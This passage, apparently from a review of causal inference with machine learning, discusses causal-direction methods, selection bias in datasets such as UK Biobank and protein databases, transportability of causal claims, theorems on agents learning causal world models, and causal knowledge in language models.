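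*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no change in conditions is needed. Tamim trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and infers that the one that reaches a fixed error in fewer steps is predicting from the cause. In simulations, this was right in all 30 runs when Y was a sine or exponential function of X plus noise. For a cubic function, it was right in 26 of 30 runs with standardised variables and 6 of 30 without, so scale matters here too. It gave no useful answer for linear Gaussian data, as theory predicts. On 108 Tübingen pairs, Tamim reports 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for always choosing the more common direction.

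This result is open to doubt because its proof relies on Tamim's unproved claim that the backward network has a higher minimum error. In the example of X and a coin flip, the lowest possible squared error, as a share of the output's variance, is 0.27 forwards but 0.25 backwards. The theorem excludes straight-line functions like the one in this example, but the backward error would still be lower if the function gave 2.1 instead of 2 at its highest point.

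The result on the real pairs is also puzzling. Training stops when a network's squared error on standardised data falls below 0.05, which requires the input to account for about 95% of the variation in the output. Age predicts wages much less well than that. For many real pairs, both networks would presumably reach the limit of 10,000 steps and tie. Tamim does report that the vast majority of scores were near zero, which is hard to reconcile with 96% accuracy.

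Tamim counts the function Y = X² as 30 correct answers out of 30 in one table but describes it as a failure elsewhere. He says it fails because the function is not one-to-one, which makes the direction impossible to identify from additive noise. Mooij and colleagues cite a theorem that implies the opposite. Tamim's paper is a single-author preprint, and its claims need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

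### Comparing models in both directions

Anyone who has the original records can train networks to predict each variable from the other and check whether each network's errors on new cases depend on its input. They can also compare how many bits it takes to describe the data in each order, as Jin and colleagues did, or see which model needs less retraining on records from new conditions. Unlike the usual accuracy scores, these comparisons provide evidence about direction, but only if assumptions such as additive noise hold.

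A single trained network rarely provides enough information for any of these methods. In the coin-flip example, a network trained to minimise squared error would learn to predict X + 0.5, even if the spread of the noise grew with X. A network that gave a probability for every value of Y would show whether the noise was independent of X, but testing the backward direction also requires knowing how often each value of X occurs. Suppose Y is X plus Gaussian noise. The backward direction fits if X is Gaussian and fails if X is evenly spread over a range, yet the ideal network for predicting Y from X is the same in both cases. The network's weights therefore need not record how X is distributed, and they do not record how quickly the network learned.

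A generative model trained on both variables together represents both directions, so researchers could draw samples from it and run the tests on those samples. At best, the results would match those of a test on the original records. Any error in the model could create a dependence that the records do not contain, or hide one that they do.

The procedure that picks the direction with the weaker dependence still identifies one variable as the cause when a hidden variable drives both X and Y. Mooij and colleagues found that some methods still did reasonably well when they added a hidden common cause to a pair in which one variable did affect the other. But they point out that in epidemiology and economics the direction is often already known, and the open question is whether a hidden common cause produces the correlation. They do not claim that their methods can answer that question.

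## How does the selection of data change what a model learns?

Two variables can correlate in a dataset because both affect which cases enter it, even if neither affects the other and no hidden variable affects both.

If two unrelated traits each occur in half of a group of 400 people, then 100 people have both traits, 100 have only the first, 100 have only the second and 100 have neither. A hospital that records everyone with at least one trait would record 300 of them. Half of the recorded people with the first trait also have the second, while everyone recorded without the first trait must have the second to be in the records. A network trained on these records would predict the second trait with a probability of 50% for people who have the first and 100% for people who don't. Those figures are right for the hospital's next patient, but in the population the probability is 50% either way.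 As with the asthma rule, a test on held-out records would not expose the error.

Inclusion in the dataset is a collider here, like the car's failure to start. Selection can also do damage without creating a correlation, by leaving some kinds of case out of the records entirely or by filling the records with patterns that come from researchers' habits.

### How much correlation selection creates

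The distortion depends on each kind of case's chance of entering the dataset. Write s₁₁ for that chance when X and Y are both 1, s₁₀ when only X is 1, and so on. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds of Y=1 when X is 1 with the odds when X is 0. An odds ratio of 1 means no correlation. Selection changes it as follows:

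odds ratio in the dataset = odds ratio in the population × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁).

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that when two uncorrelated traits each affect the chance of being included in a sample, they stay uncorrelated in the sample only if their effects on that chance multiply exactly. For example, if each trait doubles the chance, having both must quadruple it.

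Selection can reproduce the table that worlds A, B and C share. Suppose that X and Y are independent genes, each active in half of all cells, and a laboratory's quality filter discards three quarters of the cells in which the two genes disagree:

| | Share of all cells | Chance of passing the filter | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Only X active | 25% | 25% | 10% |
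| Only Y active | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Neither active | 25% | 100% | 40% |

A network would again learn that Y is active in 80% of cells with X active and 20% of the others. Nothing in the cells connects the genes, so forcing X on would leave Y active in half of the cells. But if the researchers passed the experimental cells through the same filter, they would see Y active in 80% of the remaining cells with X forced on and 20% of those with X forced off. Even a randomised experiment can therefore show a large effect that doesn't exist if selection happens after the intervention and depends on the outcome.

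Selecting data by only one of two variables can't create a correlation between them, but it can still make predictions wrong. If a laboratory in world A kept every cell with Y active and a quarter of the rest, Y would appear active in 94% of the cells where X is active and 50% of the cells where it is not, instead of 80% and 20%. If the laboratory selected cells by X alone, the percentages would stay at 80% and 20%.

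### Patients and volunteers

Early Covid-19 research relied on data with this problem. Griffith and colleagues consider a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, in which only front-line health workers and people with severe symptoms were tested. Everyone else in the data was severely ill, so health workers would appear to have milder disease even if heavy exposure at work made their illness worse than average.

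Another example concerns ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms of Covid-19, after adjustment for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. An earlier, smaller version of the data gave an odds ratio above four. Among users who had taken a Covid-19 test, the drugs looked slightly protective. The app's researchers calculated that uneven participation could have produced the original association, though this doesn't prove that it did.

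Selection for testing was related to many characteristics besides symptoms and occupation. Griffith and colleagues studied UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, 1,410 of whom had Covid-19 test data at the time. Of 2,556 recorded characteristics, 811 were associated with being tested, including air pollution, diet and ancestry. Any of these could correlate with infection among the tested people purely because of who got a test.

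UK Biobank's volunteers were already an unusual group. The project invited 9.2 million people, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compares these participants with census records of the people who could have been invited. In the census, 9.3% reported poor health, but only 4.4% of the volunteers did. All 21 associations compared differed between the two sources, and some had the opposite sign. People born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely in UK Biobank, presumably because older people in poor health were the least willing to volunteer.

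Developers now train large networks on these records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes Delphi-2M, a transformer trained on data from 0.4 million UK Biobank participants to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It also worked on the records of 1.9 million Danes without any change to its parameters. Its developers applied explanation methods to its predictions and found clusters of diseases that tend to occur together, but also biases learned from the training data.

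### Missing regions

Protein databases contain far more sequences from some organisms than from others. Protein language models train on these databases by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They assign each sequence a likelihood, which protein designers often treat as a sign of how well the protein would work. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that sequences from certain species receive higher likelihoods whatever the protein, largely because the databases contain more sequences from those species. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein. Designers who raise a protein's likelihood may therefore make it resemble proteins from well-sampled species. Ding and Steinhardt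 showed that this can hinder attempts to make proteins withstand heat. Adaptations found in organisms from hot springs are among the features that may be lost.

*Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2025) compared the likelihoods from protein language models with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, each showing how mutations changed one protein. The models predicted these changes poorly when the original protein had a low likelihood. Accuracy rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, especially in the largest models. Extra training on a protein's relatives improved predictions for low-likelihood proteins but worsened them for high-likelihood ones.

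Viruses are among the groups with little training data. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 cellular entries for every viral one in a database used to train the ESM family of models. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids, out of 20, that a model is choosing between when it guesses a hidden one. One model's median perplexity was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. Increasing the number of parameters from 300 million to 6 billion raised the share of human-virus proteins with a perplexity below 5 from about 5% to only 17%.

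Scarcity may not be the only reason. The same model had a median perplexity of 5.3 on cellular proteins released after its training, so it can predict a protein well without having seen it. Bigot and colleagues conclude that exposure alone does not explain the gap and that viruses also evolve under different constraints. Their test can't fully separate these causes, because a new cellular protein usually has many relatives in the training data and a viral one has few. *CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for protein models that train on successive batches of data, adds some contrary evidence. Bacterial proteins had much lower perplexity than the others, but within finer groups the models did not do significantly better on the more common ones.

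Models may also fill gaps in their knowledge with what was common in their training data. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) tested a language model that describes a protein's function from its sequence. The model's errors were biased towards the organisms most common in its training data, especially humans, and a typical mistake was a fluent, coherent description of the wrong protein.

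Uneven research effort also creates gaps within a species. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a review, notes that databases favour protein families that are easy to test in the laboratory. A similar preference for well-studied genes would distort a map of which genes affect which. Suppose two genes each affect 20 of 2,000 others, and biologists have tested the first against all 2,000 but the second against only 100. A database of known links would list 20 for the first gene and about one for the second. A model that treated unlisted pairs as unconnected would learn that the first gene affects far more genes than the second.

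Failed experiments are missing too. *Rolling the dice again*, by the team whose study of chemical reactions is described below, explains that the chemical literature reports almost only successes, and that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed can't predict which will fail.

### Researchers' habits

The number of published reactions that use an ingredient depends on how often chemists tried it as well as how often it worked. If they try one ingredient 1,000 times and succeed 10% of the time, they can report 100 successes. If they try a second ingredient 50 times and succeed 20% of the time, they can report only 10 successes. A model trained on the reports could easily rank the first ingredient higher, even though the second has twice the success rate.

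Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested whether the ingredients chemists use most often work better than less popular ones. They studied crystals made by heating metal oxides in water with an amine, a type of organic molecule. In a database of 5,010 such structures, the most popular 17% of the 415 amines appeared in 79% of the structures. The researchers ran about ten reactions with each of 55 amines, some popular and some not, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random. They obtained at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the 28 others. Cost and availability did not explain the preference either, so the researchers attributed it to human choice.

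They then trained models to predict whether a reaction would succeed, some on 467 reactions that students had chosen, including failures, and others on 370 random ones. Both sets of reactions covered the same 37 amines, so they differed only in the reaction conditions. On 110 new reactions with other amines, the best model trained on the students' choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. These two models disagreed on 23 reactions, and the one trained on random reactions was right on 16 of them. The new reactions also had random conditions, which probably favoured that model. Further experiments used two amines for which each model predicted successes that the other did not. In these, the model trained on the students' choices was right 16 times out of 20, and the other was right 12 times.

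Hiding any of six features of the amines, such as whether the molecule contains a ring, made the model trained on random reactions less accurate but did not affect the model trained on the students' choices. A researcher who inspected only the second model could have concluded that these features don't matter.

Drug data also contain clues to who produced them. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) linked molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, to 1,815 prolific authors who had reported them. A model given only a molecule's structure placed a correct author among its top five guesses 60% of the time. They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule would act on a given protein, using only the protein's identity and the first model's guesses about the author. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.656 for a model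 given the protein's identity and the molecule's structure. Much of such models' apparent knowledge of chemistry might therefore come from information about which laboratories work on which proteins.

The guesses about authors may instead have given the second model a compressed description of the molecule, since they were made from its structure and Blevins and Quigley could reconstruct much of that structure from them. In that case, the model's score doesn't show that it relied on the authors' habits. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on molecules from authors who do not appear in the training data, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

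### Correcting for selection

Inclusion weighting counts each case in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the dataset. In the filter example, a cell with only one of the two genes active had a 25% chance, so it counts four times. The four kinds of cell then have equal weight, and the correlation disappears. Someone who knew these chances could also correct the predictions of a finished network. The network gives odds of 4 to 1 that Y is active when X is, but cells with both genes active were four times as likely to pass the filter as cells with X alone, so the true odds are even.

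Weighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of inclusion. The hospital in the first example never records people with neither trait, so weighting its records cannot recover the 100 people in that group. The analyst needs outside information, such as the size of the whole population. Weighting also requires the analyst to know everything that affects inclusion and is related to the variables under study. Griffith and colleagues stress that nobody can check either condition from the selected data alone.

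Van Alten and colleagues estimated the chances of inclusion in UK Biobank by comparing volunteers with the census on characteristics such as age, education, region and health. Weighting based on these estimates removed 87% of the bias on average in one set of associations. That figure overstates the benefit a little, because the variables in each association had also helped to set the weights. When the researchers left those variables out, the weights still removed about 69%, which is a better guide to how well weighting works for characteristics that the census doesn't record. Weighting can change the results considerably. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, they died at 2.03 times the rate.

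Weighting makes the estimates more accurate but also noisier, because a few under-represented people count heavily. The weighted UK Biobank was only as informative as a representative sample 32% of its size. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) applied the weights to the search for genetic variants linked to ten traits. The estimated effects of known variants grew by 11% for years of education and shrank by 16% for breast cancer. But the number of variants that passed the usual significance threshold for body mass index fell from 1,205 to 127, and the researchers can't say how many of the lost variants were false and how many were missed because the estimates were noisier. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler and colleagues, 2023) used weights built from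 a smaller survey and found that weighting mostly changed the size of genetic effects and seldom their direction.

A causal graph can show whether it is possible to correct selection bias. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) describes how Bareinboim and Pearl added a node S to the graph in 2012, with S=1 for cases in the dataset and arrows into S from whatever affects inclusion. In the simplest graph, where X causes Y, P(Y | X) can be recovered from the selected data if inclusion depends only on X, but not if it depends on Y. Bareinboim and others published this result in 2014, as *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) reports.

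Data on other variables can sometimes correct for selection. In the aspirin example, suppose the data come from a clinic where 90% of patients have severe headaches, compared with half of the population, and only severity affects who attends. Among patients who take aspirin, headaches still last in 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones. Adjusting for severity with the clinic's proportions gives an estimate that 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 37% of headaches would last if everyone took aspirin. Using the population's proportions, which a survey could supply, gives the correct 25%. If people came to the clinic because their headaches had lasted a long time, the 10% and 40% would also be wrong, and a survey of severity would not be enough.

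*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives a more general criterion from Bareinboim and Tian. The effect of an action can be recovered if the rules for causal graphs allow analysts to rewrite it as ordinary conditional probabilities that selection doesn't change. An effect that fails this criterion may still be recoverable. To use the criterion, analysts need to know the graph, including the arrows into S, which they can't learn from the selected data.

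Researchers who collect data at random do not have to reconstruct how it was selected. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options for an experiment, excluding the impossible or impractical ones, and sampling from the rest. Random sampling also makes the chosen conditions interventions, as in a randomised trial, provided that the researchers record the failures. In studies of people, random invitations are not enough if most of those invited decline.

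### Signs of selection inside a model

Nobody could detect the laboratory's filter by inspecting a network trained on the two genes, because the filtered data match the data from worlds A, B and C.

A reader with outside knowledge may still notice a correlation that can't be real. In genetic data from UK Biobank and the company 23andMe, people's sex appears to be partly inherited through chromosomes that men and women share. Van Alten and colleagues note that no known biological mechanism could cause this, and that the pattern doesn't appear in datasets that enrol people more passively. It probably arises because some genetic variants affect men's willingness to take part differently from women's. Most false correlations look more plausible than this one, so a reader would have no reason to question them.

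Regions that the training data covers thinly are easier to detect in a model. Bigot and colleagues examined the activations of an ESM model and found that a single direction accounted for 73% of the variation between sequences. Position along it had a correlation of 0.96 with perplexity, and the sequences ran from cellular proteins through viral ones to random strings of amino acids. The model handles proteins far along this direction badly, so a protein's position is a useful warning about any readout that concerns it. But the position doesn't show whether the database lacks such proteins because nobody collected them or because they are rare in nature.

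Researchers with access to the training data can also use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were given more or less weight. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel applied them to the likelihoods of four proteins and found that some of the most influential examples for a protein were sequences similar to it (a sign of shared ancestry, which a later section treats as a confounder). Influence functions can only rank examples that are in the training data, so they can't estimate how missing ones would have changed the model.

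## Outside its training data, where does a relation read from a model still hold?

A correlation can be correct for the training data and fail elsewhere, even if nobody filtered the data. A relation's domain of validity is the set of populations, ranges and conditions in which it holds. To judge whether a new case falls within that domain, we need to know how the case differs from the training data and whether the relation depends on those differences.

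### Changes in inputs and changes in mechanism

A change in inputs alters how often each value of a cause occurs, while a change in mechanism alters how a variable responds to its causes. The chemical that switched X on in more of world A's cells changed only the inputs, so the 80% still held. A mutation in the stretch of DNA through which X acts on Y would change the mechanism, and might change the 80%.

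In world B, the same readout depends on a hidden variable, U, that drives both genes. X matches U in 90% of cells, and Y matches it in 87.5%. In another tissue, X might match U only half the time. Among cells with X active, U would then be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and P(Y=1 | X=1) would be 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5. If X matched U in only 10% of cells, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2.

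| Cells in which X matches U | Y active where X happens to be active | Y active after someone switches X on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

Y responds to U in the same way in all three tissues. X and Y are each active in half of the cells in each tissue, so a user who monitored the network's inputs would notice nothing unusual. A network trained on the first tissue would keep predicting 80%, and the user could discover the error only by measuring Y.

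The 50% in the last column also holds only in some settings, because it is an average over U. In a tissue where U is 1 in 90% of cells, Y would be active in 80% of them whatever anyone did to X. The finding that X has no effect on Y would still hold there.

A relation read from a model can also fail when no mechanism has changed but the inputs fall outside the range of the training data, as they did for the weather model trained without strong cyclones.

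### Carrying a causal claim to a new population

Doctors in one country may want to use the results of a drug trial from another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability describes when this is justified. Analysts draw the causal graph that the two populations share and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. They can then work out from the graph which quantities carry over and which they have to measure again.

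| What differs in the new population | What to measure again | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| How common severe headaches are | The share of severe headaches | The response to aspirin at each level of severity |
| How quickly the body breaks down a drug | Blood levels of people who take the drug | The chance of recovery at each blood level |
| How people rate the same pain | Nothing | The whole effect |
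| How headaches of a given severity respond to aspirin | The effect itself | Nothing |

The first case requires reweighting by severity, as the clinic's data did. In a town where 70% of headaches are severe, giving everyone aspirin would cut the share of lasting headaches from 48% to 31%, compared with a cut from 40% to 25% in the original population.

For the drug that the body breaks down, suppose 80% of the trial's patients reached a high blood level, and 70% of people with a high level recover, compared with 30% of the others. The trial would find 62% recovery. If only half of the patients in the new country reach a high level, 50% will recover. Blood tests could replace a second trial, provided the drug affects recovery only through its blood level and nothing else influences both.

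In the third case, correcting for the difference would introduce an error. Headaches might be equally severe in two countries, but people in one of them understate their pain, so only a quarter report a severe headache when half have one. An analyst who reweighted the results by reported severity would expect 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5% of headaches to last with aspirin, but the right answer is still 25%. The records would look the same if that country had fewer severe headaches, so the analyst has to know why the ratings differ to tell the two situations apart.

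Sometimes the differences between environments rule out an exact answer but still allow a useful range. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) derive bounds on how well each action would work in a new environment and use them to discard actions that cannot be the best.

A network that predicts lasting headaches from aspirin use alone combines the drug's effect and the mix of patients into one number, and nobody can separate them from that number alone. A network that also takes severity as an input keeps the part that still holds for a different mix of patients. But the reader still needs a causal graph to know that severity is the right variable to adjust for.

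### What an agent must know in order to adapt

A trained system might adapt to new conditions without causal knowledge, by relying on other tendencies that its architecture and training give it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that this is impossible for adaptation of a sufficiently strong kind. Their theorem concerns an agent's regret, which is how far its average payoff falls short of the best achievable. It applies under these conditions:

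- The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Predicting a label is a decision of this kind.
- The best decision depends on how the variables in the environment are distributed.
- The agent's regret stays small after any local intervention on any variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable using only its own value, for example by fixing it, shifting it or reversing it.

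The agent is allowed to know which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that adapt without knowing.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

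For almost every task that meets the conditions, the agent's decisions under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, and so does not affect the best decision. The recovered model is exact if the regret is zero, but when the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

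The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition by induction. An agent that keeps its payoff high despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of its payoff affect that payoff, then how the causes of those causes affect them, and so on.

The proof recovers the probabilities by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In the running example, an agent could guess whether gene Y is active and score a point when it is right. A researcher tells the agent that Y has been set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise X has been set to 1. Y is then active with probability

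(1 − q) × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).

The best guess changes from "active" to "inactive" when this falls below 0.5. In world A, that happens at q = 0.375, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. In worlds B and C, the best guess is "inactive" for any q above 0. The researcher can therefore calculate P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) without examining any cells, by dividing 0.5 by 1 − q at the value of q where the guess changes.

A different mixture separates B from C. The agent sees X before it guesses, and the researcher sets Y to 1 with probability r and to 0 otherwise. In world C, X still follows Y, so an agent that sees X active should guess "active" when r exceeds 0.2. In worlds A and B, X contains no information about Y once the researcher has set Y, so the agent should guess "active" only when r exceeds 0.5.

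The theorem does not cover a network trained on one set of passive records, because nothing guarantees that the network will have low regret after an intervention. Richens and Everitt describe a classifier whose labels cause its features. Even if it learns the joint distribution of features and labels perfectly, it still needs the causal direction to adapt to shifts in both. Unlabelled examples from the new conditions could in principle reveal that direction.

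The theorem therefore does not help microscope AI much. A developer could try to get a suitable agent by training it under many interventions, but the training data would then be interventional. Nobody could test a finished system on every intervention, including those on variables that nobody has recorded.

The later paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) relaxes some of the conditions, extending the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as most real actions do.

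Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced adaptation to new environments with the pursuit of varied goals in a fixed one. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and goals that consist of up to n steps in order. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its choices determine P with an error of at most

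√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A researcher can estimate the probability of an event by offering an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and inferring from its action which one is more likely to succeed. If the event's probability is 50% and the agent does at least 80% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate would be within about 8 percentage points. The method doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can act optimally without knowing the probabilities.

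Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

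The knowledge in these later results is also weaker than a full causal model. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action changes the state as a whole, but if X and Y change within the same time step, that knowledge is almost always compatible with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. They caution that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model of the world, not that the agent uses it to plan.

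### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

A network may predict accurately over a wide domain without containing the law a scientist would want from it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits, which follow a known law. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

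The researchers then trained the network further on small datasets for a new task, in which the output depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newton's mechanics. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should generalise correctly from these examples. But this network often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

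They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions across 10,000 solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

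That comparison model had an advantage. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so it is hard to infer one of the two masses in the formula from records of positions. This may explain part of the failure, but not all of it, because the records contain the distances and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with networks trained on sequences of Othello moves. When they trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move. Likewise, the orbit network could predict positions without representing forces, so training did not require it to represent them.

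Earlier researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, as Vafa and colleagues note, but they had built his laws of motion into its architecture. The extra knowledge came from an assumption, as it did with the neural causal models described earlier.

### Causal features in real datasets

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), found that models using only the causes of an outcome worked worse in new places than models that also used other features. One might expect the reverse, since a causal relation should survive changes that break other correlations. They collected 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several groups or settings, and sorted the features by causal role using published research and expert advice. For predicting diabetes, they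 counted education and sex as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They counted obesity as an arguable cause, because treatment for diabetes can also lead to weight gain.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causes, both in the settings they were trained on and in new ones. The models that used every feature also lost less accuracy in new settings. Adding known effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new settings. Methods designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

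Nastl and Hardt say that this does not contradict the theory. The theory guarantees only that a model using all the direct causes of an outcome has the smallest worst-case error if interventions can change the features by any amount and the outcome's own mechanism stays the same. In their datasets, some causes were probably missing, and the changes between settings may have been mild. In their simulations, causal features gave the best predictions only after a strong shift.

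World B shows how this can happen. If the records include U, a model that uses U alone is right in 87.5% of cells in every tissue, and adding X doesn't improve it. If the records leave out U, a model restricted to recorded causes has no inputs and is right half the time. A model that uses X is right in 80% of the original cells, and in 72.5% of cells in a tissue where X matches U in 80% of cells. The model that uses X does worse than the restricted model only in tissues where X matches U in fewer than half of the cells.

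Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the datasets where the gap was largest. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled as causes, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables confounded the relations. Nastl and Hardt had acknowledged possible confounding, and had checked that misclassifying any single feature would not alter their findings.

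Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended on one causal feature, several non-causal ones and noise. A model that used every feature predicted better when the outcome's relation to the non-causal features stayed the same, but a model that used only the causal feature predicted better when that relation reversed. If the features are independent and the non-causal part and the noise each have a variance of 1, the causal model's average squared error is 2 in both cases, while the other model's rises from 1 to 5 after the reversal. The researchers built the reversal into the simulation, so it does not show how often such reversals occur. In Nastl and Hardt's datasets, the non-causal features were apparently stable enough to be worth using.

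### Stating a readout's domain

A network returns an output for almost any input, so the limits of a readout have to come from its user. A useful statement names the population in the records, the range of values and combinations that occurred, and the conditions that stayed fixed but could have been different. It should also specify whether the readout supports a prediction or a claim about an intervention. For three of the readouts above, it might look like this:

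| Readout | Population | Range | Conditions held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients with asthma die less often | Adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988 | Patients whom doctors admitted to hospital | The hospitals' rules for intensive care |
| Y is active in 80% of cells with X active (world B) | Cells from the original tissue | X either on or off | X matches U in 90% of cells |
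| The network's forecast of a planet's next position | Simulated planets around a single sun, with orbits shaped like those of known exoplanets | Steps of one week or six months | The planets do not pull on each other |

The first two are predictions and don't reliably show what would happen if asthma or X were changed. The orbit forecast comes from a simulation with known rules, so its fixed conditions are easy to list. For real data, the list is never complete, since world B's condition involves a variable that nobody recorded.

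Testing a relation on whole settings left out of training, such as a hospital or a type of cell, can show whether it holds despite the kinds of differences between those settings. Machlanski and colleagues point out that a correlation with no causal basis can still be stable across every setting in a study. A stable result supports using the relation in similar settings, but gives much less support for relying on it when planning a change that none of them included, such as treating pneumonia patients at home.

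## What causal knowledge does a language model take from text?

A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, which is as passive as learning from hospital files. But much of that text describes interventions. A trial report gives the results for patients whom researchers randomly assigned to a drug, and a repair manual explains which valve to close to stop a leak. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data do not become observational when someone reads about them in a paper.

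### Text as a record of experiments

Text can contain information that distinguishes between worlds when measurements alone cannot. Suppose that a model's training text includes the table of gene activity that worlds A and B share, and a report from a laboratory that forced X on in every cell. In the report, Y is active in 80% of cells in world A and 50% in world B. The model can then answer a question about the intervention by repeating the reported percentage.

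Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because text can contain the causal assumptions that measurements lack. They illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, three fair coins describe each country, and the first stands for wealth. Chocolate consumption is high if the first and second coins both land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the first and third do.

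In this example, a quarter of all countries have many laureates, compared with half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter, because wealth drives both variables and neither affects the other. A network trained only on chocolate consumption and laureates would learn the rate of one half. A reader who also knew these causal relationships could work out that the chance would stay at a quarter.

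That calculation requires the rate as well as the causal graph, and language models may not have learned the rate. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' figures for real populations with large surveys and found them consistently and substantially wrong. In the aspirin example, a model might have learned from text that headache severity is a confounder but have the wrong figure for the share of headaches that are severe, and so miscalculate the effect of giving everyone the drug.

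### The causal-parrots dispute

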